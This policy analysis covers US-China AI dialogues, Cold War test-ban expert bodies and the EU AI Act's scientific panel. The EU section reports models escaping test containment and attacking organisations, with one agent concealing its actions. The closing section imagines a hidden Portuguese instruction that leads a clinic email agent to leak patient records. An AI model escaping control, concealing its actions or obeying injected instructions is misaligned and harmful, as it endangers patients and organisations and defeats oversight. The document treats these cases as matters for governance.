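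Like the group that met in Thailand, the teams worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the American scenarios. She described accidents that either country could have caused, so that nobody had to defend their own side. When the group met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The scenarios covered mistakes by AI-enabled weapons, disinformation, and the use of large models to advise commanders in battle. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed what it feared most.

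Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which appeared shortly before the official talks of May 2024, reports some agreement between the two teams. Both wanted AI-enabled weapons to comply with international law and to operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The first point added little to either side's obligations, because the law of war already applies to any weapon, and the second leaves open what counts as appropriate.

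### Twenty-five terms

The participants kept finding that they meant different things by the same words, so they set up a working group on terminology. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, said they were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had managed to publish a joint glossary of nuclear terms. In Munich in February 2024 the teams discussed their first six entries, which included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". By April, according to Xiao and her colleague Zhu Rongsheng, they had reached consensus on 25 terms. Brookings and CISS published the glossary that August.

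"Consensus" may overstate what the teams achieved. According to Brookings, they compared the definitions that each government's own agencies had published, rather than trying to find a single definition that everyone could accept. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua scholar who joined the working group in 2023, similarly described its discussion of "meaningful human control" as an effort to understand why the two countries see it differently. The agreement therefore seems to be partly about what each side means. A treaty would need more than that, but it could be enough for an official who has to interpret a message quickly.

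Different definitions of autonomous weapons, for example, could cause a misunderstanding between the two governments. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. If a Chinese drone picked its own target and sank an American patrol boat, although its operator could have recalled it, Beijing could truthfully say that it had not used an autonomous weapon by its own definition. American officials who knew only their own definition would then conclude that a person had chosen the target and that the attack was deliberate.

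The teams could not agree on how to separate autonomy from intelligence. A sea mine explodes without human approval but has little intelligence, while a program that analyses a whole battlefield may have no means of firing. Which of them a rule covers would therefore depend on whether it limits autonomy or intelligence. Xiao and Zhu see the dispute as a sign of how hard arms control for AI will be. They suggest that unofficial experts grade weapons on both qualities, using published information.

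Americans and Chinese also differed over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every domain. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who specialises in cybersecurity, doubted that the methods then in use would lead to it, though Xiao said Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves. Schneider thought the label mattered less than what leaders believed. If a commander thinks a system's judgement is as good as a general's, she may let it make a general's decisions, even if she is wrong.

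### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua group had already agreed by the spring of that year that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision and take responsibility for it.

Xiao and Zhu report that the two think tanks also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so both governments could learn about the group's work. At the January 2025 event, Kahl said the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim credit for it. Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since a list of definitions doesn't give a president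 a reason to make a commitment.

The United States made its half of the promise before the group published its account of it, committing itself in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Kahl was the Pentagon's policy chief at the time, so the idea may well have come into the dialogue from the US government.

An obvious explanation for China's agreement, other than the dialogue, is that a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia in May 2024 to match the American commitment. The promise also demanded little of either country, because no leader has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and the presidents set up no way to check that either side was keeping it.

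A historian would need evidence to show that the dialogue made a difference, such as a Chinese document in which officials resisted the promise until they had read a summary from CISS, or a negotiator's account that traced the wording to the group. Without such evidence, the most plausible claim is that when Washington asked for the promise, Beijing could consult Chinese experts who had already discussed it with Americans and found nothing in it to fear.

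### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their envoys met in Geneva the following May. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official who takes part in the Track II dialogue, called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic". He said the two sides had not prepared properly and arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. Their public statements afterwards fit this description. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Hass may have used harsher language because he works for an organisation that runs a rival venue, but the Biden administration never held a second meeting.

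Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to resume official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), the talks were part of the countries' regular trade consultations, alongside tariffs and investment. This arrangement brings AI to the attention of powerful officials, but also makes it easier for a dispute over chips to interrupt the safety discussions.

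When Xi visited Washington later that week, the governments announced a standing dialogue, which they named differently, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, wherever the Chinese version uses "AI". Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the Americans would report an "SI incident" that involved an ordinary chatbot, so the governments would benefit from a glossary of their own.

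The leaders signed no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The details were left for a further session in November. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss), gives a Chinese view of what should be on the agenda. The writer, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had spoken to people on the Chinese negotiating side and to a core participant in Track II talks, and suggested three subjects:

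- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each country must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if it fails to do so
- how to place AI in a broader framework in which China takes a full part and other countries have a voice

The second item goes well beyond what American officials described. Bessent described the alert channel in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but did not mention any consequence for staying silent. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an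 alert.

Outside experts also had modest hopes. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October discussion at which Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing". The governments would start by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and gradually share more. This would reduce the risk of disclosing capabilities. James Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought shared principles and standards were more realistic.

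Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave more than one version of the agreement, saying both that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. Under the narrower version, the drone in the earlier example might be allowed to sink the patrol boat without human approval. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

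Xi's public position is consistent with Bessent's account. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The agreement also resembles the equally vague principle of human oversight that the Brookings-Tsinghua teams had accepted by 2024.

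It is unclear whether the promised November session of the AI dialogue took place. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen cover the leaders' meeting and don't mention a separate session. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next), with a caption that still described the session as due that month. Officials may have postponed it, held it quietly or counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised. There is no public record that the session settled what each side must report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

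### The argument over Track II

Hass has heard plenty of scepticism about Track II, both inside government and since leaving it. The participants have no authority, so they can reach agreements that don't change what an army does. David Edelman, another former official in the Brookings group, accepts this and, like George Shultz, regards it as an advantage. He said in Brookings' podcast that experts can look for overlap between the two countries' policies while their governments keep "total deniability". But a government can also adopt an idea without saying where it came from, which leaves the organisers with little proof that their work matters.

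A harsher criticism is that governments can exploit these meetings. They can send loyal experts to repeat the official line, learn what the other side is thinking, and point to the dialogue as evidence of goodwill. The Brookings-Tsinghua group is vulnerable to some of this. The reports that CISS sends to Chinese departments could bring a good idea to someone able to use it, but they could equally contain intelligence about the Americans, and the US side could pass on information about the Chinese in the same way. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The Americans therefore had more to learn from the dialogue, if their counterparts were free to share information.

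Sceptics can also point to how few results the group can show after years of exploring confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce the risk of war by making each side's behaviour easier to predict. Xiao and Zhu describe this work as exploratory and don't report that the teams agreed on any particular measure. Xiao said in 2025 that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and to some degree limited. Hass answers that progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. That may be true, but a dialogue that was making no progress would also go long periods without visible results.

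Edelman's best argument is that officials don't have time to sit through a hundred hours of discussion or write a 50-page study of every issue, so they rely on outsiders to do it. This holds whether or not the group influenced Biden or Xi. Specialists took many months to compare 25 military terms in two languages, far longer than any summit lasts. The events of September 2026 support his argument, because a person involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that the two sides had left specific questions until November for lack of time.

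### A role beside official talks

Meserole and his colleagues started the dialogue because the two countries were barely talking about AI. That is no longer true, so unofficial experts now need a better justification than keeping the two countries in contact. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi planned to meet four times in 2026, and that Bessent said American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year.

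One benefit of the Track II dialogue is that it can carry on when official talks stop, as it did during the gap of more than two years in the official AI talks after Geneva. But it isn't fully independent of politics. Xiao said that new sanctions made meetings harder to arrange, and Chan argues that a "green light from the top" matters a great deal on the Chinese side. If relations became bad enough to end the official dialogue, the unofficial one would suffer as well.

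The experts can also discuss subjects that fit awkwardly into the official talks. Bessent and He are economic officials, so the trade consultations they lead are poorly suited to comparing definitions of an autonomous weapon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments have agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, but that work might not cover AI. Edelman notes that intergovernmental meetings generally exclude companies, although private firms build the most advanced AI. Unofficial meetings can invite engineers from those firms.

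The group's experience with scenarios could be especially useful for the incident channel. Suppose an American company's model escapes its developer's control and starts attacking hospital computers in both countries. In a game, the American players would have to decide when to warn Beijing, whom to contact and how much to reveal about the model. The Chinese players might take the warning as cover for a deliberate attack. If they did, officials could change the procedure before a real incident.

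## Scientists and nuclear test bans: the precedent often cited

People who organise talks on AI often look to the Cold War for a model, as Chris Meserole did when he helped to set up the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Two groups of scientists from that period worked towards a ban on nuclear tests. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, were unofficial meetings whose participants took ideas home to their governments. From 1976 to 1996, the Group of Scientific Experts, an official body in Geneva, designed a system to detect secret tests.

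### Pugwash and the black boxes

The industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the first conference in July 1957 in Pugwash, the Canadian village where he was born. Twenty-two scientists came, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, and members still take part as individuals, so diplomats today would call the meetings Track II, or unofficial, dialogue. The organisers later broke with Eaton and were short of money for years. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an entry on the effective philanthropy website EA Forum, quotes Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who led the movement, as recalling that it "was run on a shoestring".

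A test ban was one of the early subjects. In 1958 official experts from eight countries had met in Geneva and agreed that explosions in the air were easy to detect, but that underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), they discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts that would have identified 90% of the earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

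At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed that each country accept sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on its territory to help verify a test ban. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, and in December he wrote to John F. Kennedy offering such stations and two or three on-site inspections a year. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, so it needed no black boxes.

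A proposal from a Pugwash meeting reached the Soviet leader in about three months, but the treaty didn't use it. The discussions may still have helped by showing that the Soviet government was willing to discuss verification. The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about radioactive fallout gave both leaders stronger reasons to sign an agreement.

The evidence is better for missile defence. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through. Many Soviet listeners found this perverse, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when he met Lyndon Johnson in 1967. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

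In this case the Soviet government did change its position after its scientists had heard an argument. Leading Soviet participants belonged to the Academy of Sciences and had access to senior officials, and a Soviet leader who liked an idea didn't have to persuade a legislature. But Kosygin had also heard the argument directly from the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and by 1972 the Soviets knew how expensive and unreliable their own system around Moscow was.

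### What historians conclude

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives much of the credit to the American experts who developed the theory of arms control. It treats them as an epistemic community, a concept Haas described in the same journal issue. No leader had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders' expectations depended on the experts' models and theories. Governments worried about an AI catastrophe are in a similar position.

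Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* found that Pugwash and other networks influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev onwards. This was a minority view. Many observers thought the activists had negligible influence and credited Ronald Reagan with ending the Cold War. In a later review forum published by ISSF, a network of security scholars, Evangelista acknowledged that newer research gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than his own. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) takes up his description of Cold War history as a "crowded stage", which is also a good reason to doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of one group.

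Estimates of that effect vary widely. A literature review commissioned by Open Philanthropy found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a very important role in both treaties, according to the EA Forum. Mikhail Gorbachev also reportedly told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had shaped his views on nuclear weapons, according to the same source. Open Philanthropy has funded the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so it has an interest in whether such meetings work. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest". The *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* profile on the Nobel Prize website credits Pugwash only with "useful background roles" in preparing the 1963 treaty and later ones.

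The modest descriptions fit the case of the black boxes, while the evidence on missile defence supports a somewhat stronger claim. Historians still disagree after six decades, so it is unsurprising that nobody can say how much unofficial talks contributed to the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons.

### How earthquake data reveal a nuclear test

If a country explodes a bomb deep enough underground, no radioactive debris reaches the surface, but the ground still shakes. The explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and mainly produces compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger side-to-side waves. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

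Seismologists work out the distance to a source from the gap between the arrival times of its faster and slower waves. If the fastest wave travels at 8 kilometres a second and a slower one at 3.5, they take about 88 and 200 seconds to arrive from a source 700 kilometres away, so a gap of 112 seconds indicates that distance. To find the direction, seismologists use an array, a group of sensors spread over an area. A computer shifts the sensors' recordings in time to line up waves from one direction and adds them, which strengthens the signal relative to the background noise.

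The signal can still mislead people. In the 1980s American officials suspected that Soviet tests were breaking an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. In 1988 each country set off a similar-sized explosion while the other's scientists took measurements at the site. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna report in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that a Norwegian array measured the American explosion at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9, a difference of about 60 times in ground motion. Once the scientists had allowed for local geology, a method based on a different type of wave put the Soviet test within the limit, and the dispute then faded.

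### Three trials in twenty years

The official group began with two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, they decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that scientists needed a standing group with a political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the Geneva forum now called the Conference on Disarmament set it up in July 1976. Governments appointed the experts, who included Americans and Soviets and adopted their main reports by consensus.

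By March 1978 the group had a basic design in which more than 50 seismic stations would send data to international centres through the network that weather services used. Stations would routinely report simple measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength, and supply full recordings on request. The group then tested the design three times.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
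| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Duration | Two months | 42 days of data | Five years |
| Data | Short measurements | Measurements and recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington area | The same three and Canberra | Washington area only |

The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the group's fourth report, found that 74% of messages in 1984 reached the data centres at first and 83% after stations resent missing ones. The figure was 96% for Europe and 40% for Peru. Most stations still measured from analogue recordings, which added a lot of work, and some staff weren't sure what counted as a "local" event. The experts had allowed two weeks to get communications working and concluded that they needed at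 least six.

The trial also led to an argument about the group's purpose. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded that some delegations said the group's work was "organically linked" with progress towards a test-ban treaty, while others replied that such matters were outside its technical responsibilities. The group reported both views and continued its work.

In 1991 communications worked much better, but the data centres disagreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four centres, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Analysts matched fewer than half of the reported signals to an event. About half the stations were in or around Europe and few were in Africa or South America, so the network picked up small quarry blasts in Europe but had large gaps elsewhere. The experts decided that a treaty should have a single data centre.

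They tried this in the third trial, which began on 1 January 1995. The centre, in Arlington, Virginia, had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. It handled the volume of data, but the group found that the centre needed better backup and security, including ways to confirm that a country had not altered its data. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) adds that recruiting countries took much longer than expected and often required one government to give another money or technical help.

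### From trial to treaty

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, while the third trial was being prepared and run. By August 1996 the trial network included 32 of the treaty's 50 planned primary stations and 38 of its 120 auxiliary ones, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The United States kept the Arlington centre running until 2000 and gave its software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

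The experts had finished their basic design 16 years before these negotiations began, so the design alone wasn't enough to produce a treaty. The end of the Cold War mattered more, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990. But when governments were ready, they had a tested system to write into the text and people from many countries who knew how to run it. This account comes from Ringdal and colleagues, who are not neutral, since Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years. However, the overlap between the two networks supports their account, and it is much firmer evidence than there is for Pugwash.

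The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3, but it has not entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

The monitoring system works anyway, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. By late 2021 the organisation that runs it had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, which also detect sound waves in the air and sea and radioactive material. The organisation's staff supply data and analysis, and member states decide for themselves whether a country has broken the treaty. This arrangement probably made the system easier to accept, though it favours countries that can afford their own seismologists.

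### What carries over to AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a careful case for the comparison. It expects several of the same problems, since inspectors would have to protect secrets, outwit well-resourced cheats, account for items with both civilian and military uses, and check companies as well as governments. But it finds that states give AI security a fairly low priority and so are less likely to accept costly checks, though that may change as the risks become more pressing. By contrast, the United States had spent about $450 million on seismic research by 1970, before the Geneva group existed.

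An online post about Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* draws lessons from it for governing military AI, and argues that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions through strategic action. But the strategists Adler studied shared a theory of how arms races work, while AI researchers have no common theory of the dangers.

The main objection is that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements used in nuclear verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can check those measurements independently against objective standards, but that no comparable method exists for detecting a harmful outcome from AI in advance. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. James Lewis also gave a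 lack of data as one reason for rejecting arms control as a model for now.

The 1988 explosions show that physical measurements can also be ambiguous, and that rivals can resolve a dispute by measuring the same thing together. This partly supports the case for joint AI tests, but AI is harder to monitor from a distance. A seismologist in Norway can record a test in Kazakhstan without anyone's permission. The nearest equivalent for AI is the data centre, whose buildings and power supply are hard to hide, but an outsider who counts the chips still won't know what the model can do. Once developers have trained a model, they can copy it to a few storage drives, which give off no signal.

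AI also differs from nuclear testing in who controls the technology. Governments ordered every nuclear test, so a promise by governments covered everyone who could break it. Private companies build the leading AI models and decide who may examine them. An AI version of the Geneva group would need the companies' cooperation, or laws that compel it, before its experts could examine those models. Experts could examine models that anyone can download without that cooperation, but a ban would be very hard to enforce for such models.

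The pace of the Geneva work would be a serious problem for AI. The experts agreed in 1987 to hold their second trial and ran its main phase in 1991. If AI institutes had begun planning a test when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and taken as long, they would only just have finished, and the models they had in mind would be obsolete. The seismologists adapted to new technology, moving from telex to satellite links, but an explosion in 1995 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1976, whereas the systems that AI testers measure keep changing.

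The Geneva group's way of working is easier to copy than its monitoring system. The International Network's joint testing exercises already resemble the group's trials: several teams process the same material and investigate why their results differ. But the seismologists had a data centre in Moscow during the Cold War, while the Network has no Chinese member. An American and a Chinese institute could each run an agreed test on the same downloadable model and compare the results. If they chose a harmless subject, such as mathematics, neither would have to reveal secrets, and they would learn whether they can trust each other's measurements before they have to rely on them.

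## The EU scientific panel: experts with a role in enforcement

The European Union's scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office already has legal powers, whereas the Geneva seismologists waited years for a treaty that could use their work. The panel can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, and the office then has two weeks to decide how to respond.

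### Choosing the experts

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Applications were open from June to September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission appointed 60 people, the maximum, on 1 June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms.

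At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The European Commission's published list includes 11 people from elsewhere, one short of the limit. Two of the 11 are American and one is Chinese. The members hold 37 nationalities between them, as many as the UN Panel's members, but 29 of the 37 are those of EU countries, Iceland or Norway.

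The rules on independence are stricter than the UN Panel's. Members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The wording on contracts leaves room for judgement, which matters because developers often pay outside specialists to test their models. Members must also declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Tucker and colleagues asked the UN Panel for this kind of disclosure.

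Members have less independence from the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The members recommend a chair from among themselves, but the Commission makes the appointment and assigns experts to most tasks. It also pays experts for work that the AI Office requests. However, members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, so they can examine a subject even if the office never asks about it.

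Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel. Yoshua Bengio is also a member, so the panel isn't fully independent of the two international assessments he leads.

### How a qualified alert works

Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "a concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models with similar capabilities or impact. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

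The procedure has five steps:

1. Members draft the alert. It must give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with any other information the members consider relevant.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which means 31 of the 60.
3. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure online system.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until the panel has supplied it.
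5. The office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, a committee of member states, and then acts.

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents or information from the company. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and may appoint panel members to do the testing. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

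Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales could therefore pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing to give information or for giving misleading answers, as well as for breaking the Act's rules on models. Even after an alert, the Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

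An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. If at least 20 members back a request for the Commission to obtain information from a company, the implementing regulation requires the AI Office to explain any refusal to the panel, but it doesn't require the Office to explain why it closed an alert.

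### The AI Board

The AI Board does a different job from the panel. It has a representative from each member state and helps national authorities apply the Act in the same way. If one country's authority treated a recruitment program as high-risk and another's did not, the Board would be the natural place to resolve the difference. The Board also advises the Commission. Its work with national authorities counts as formal regulatory coordination.

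Member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned uses of AI at the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The leaders of the scientific panel and of the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, attended to discuss how the bodies could work together.

### Powers in force, and their first use

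The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 90 has applied since the same day. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, kept that date but postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, some organisations must assess how such a system will affect people's rights before they use it, a duty that Uuk says begins on 2 December 2027. The AI Office can therefore act against a model's developer now, but national authorities must wait to enforce many of the rules on the people who use the model.

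As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a qualified alert. The panel may have sent one confidentially, since the regulation does not expressly require anyone to announce an alert, but the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting does not mention one. The panel has influenced enforcement without an alert.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In August, the Commission used its new powers for the first time and asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices). OpenAI and Anthropic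 had also supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, the experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models without adequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

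After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether each had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. This route from experts to companies is shorter and better documented than any offered by the unofficial dialogues. However, the evidence comes from the Commission, which has an interest in presenting its panel as useful, and the AI Office might well have asked such obvious questions without the panel.

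By early December the Commission was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Those investigations may depend on a legal dispute over whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing applies, since both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. It is unclear whether judges would accept the official's reading, but it seems sensible as policy, because otherwise a company could cause serious damage in Europe and avoid the rules on the grounds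 that its product wasn't ready.

### One finding in four venues

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon tests a popular AI agent that handles email for medical clinics. The agent forwards patients' records to a stranger if an incoming message contains a hidden instruction in Portuguese, but it ignores the same instruction in English. The researcher could take the finding to any of four venues.

| Venue | Who learns of it | What the public sees | Who must act |
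|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Staff of the institutes that join the test | A report, probably months later, that may not link results to named products | Nobody |
| UN Panel | The 40 members and their staff, then everyone | A brief, or a passage in the yearly report | Nobody |
| Track II meeting | The people in the room and any officials they brief | Nothing, or a summary without speakers' names | Nobody |
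| EU scientific panel | The 60 members and the AI Office, then the AI Board if the office acts | Possibly nothing until the Commission announces a measure | The AI Office must decide on an alert; the company must answer a formal request |

The International Network would be best placed to find out whether the fault is real. Several institutes could repeat the test in other languages, and native speakers could check whether a clumsy translation had caused the result. But the Network has published no joint test since July 2025, and its members have no duty to pass a finding to the developer. The AI Office is a member and could use what it learned, but it would be acting under the AI Act, not on the Network's instructions.

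The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would reach the largest audience, though it would have to rely on the researcher's evidence. It could name the company, as it named OpenAI in its September 2026 brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the brief, the breach combined three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, and warned that current training methods can produce agents that conceal their actions. A leak in one language might not merit its own brief, but it could become an example in the yearly report, like the mistranslated antibiotics. Brazil, Angola or Mozambique could then raise it at the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

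At a Track II meeting, a Chinese engineer might tell the researcher something that nobody would put in writing, such as that her company had seen the same fault in Mandarin in an unreleased product. Under the Chatham House Rule, the researcher could pass on the warning without naming its source. That might be enough to get other developers to check their own agents in more languages, but it wouldn't help a clinic decide which product to stop using.

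Before the EU panel could send an alert, its members would have to establish what caused the leak. Article 90 covers general-purpose models, so if the clinic's email software was responsible, the case would belong with national authorities. If the model was responsible, they would have to show that a fault in one language was a risk to the whole EU. They would have a good argument, because an attacker could send the Portuguese instruction to a clinic in Finland. If 31 members agreed, the AI Office could ask the developer for its test results in every EU language, test the model and require a fix. Patients might hear nothing in the meantime, because panel members must not disclose confidential information.

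The EU's general data protection law might apply sooner. If the agent had leaked real patients' records, the clinic would normally have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, and it would not need to involve any of the four venues. An alert would be more useful for the wider problem, since the clinic can't repair a model that thousands of other organisations use.

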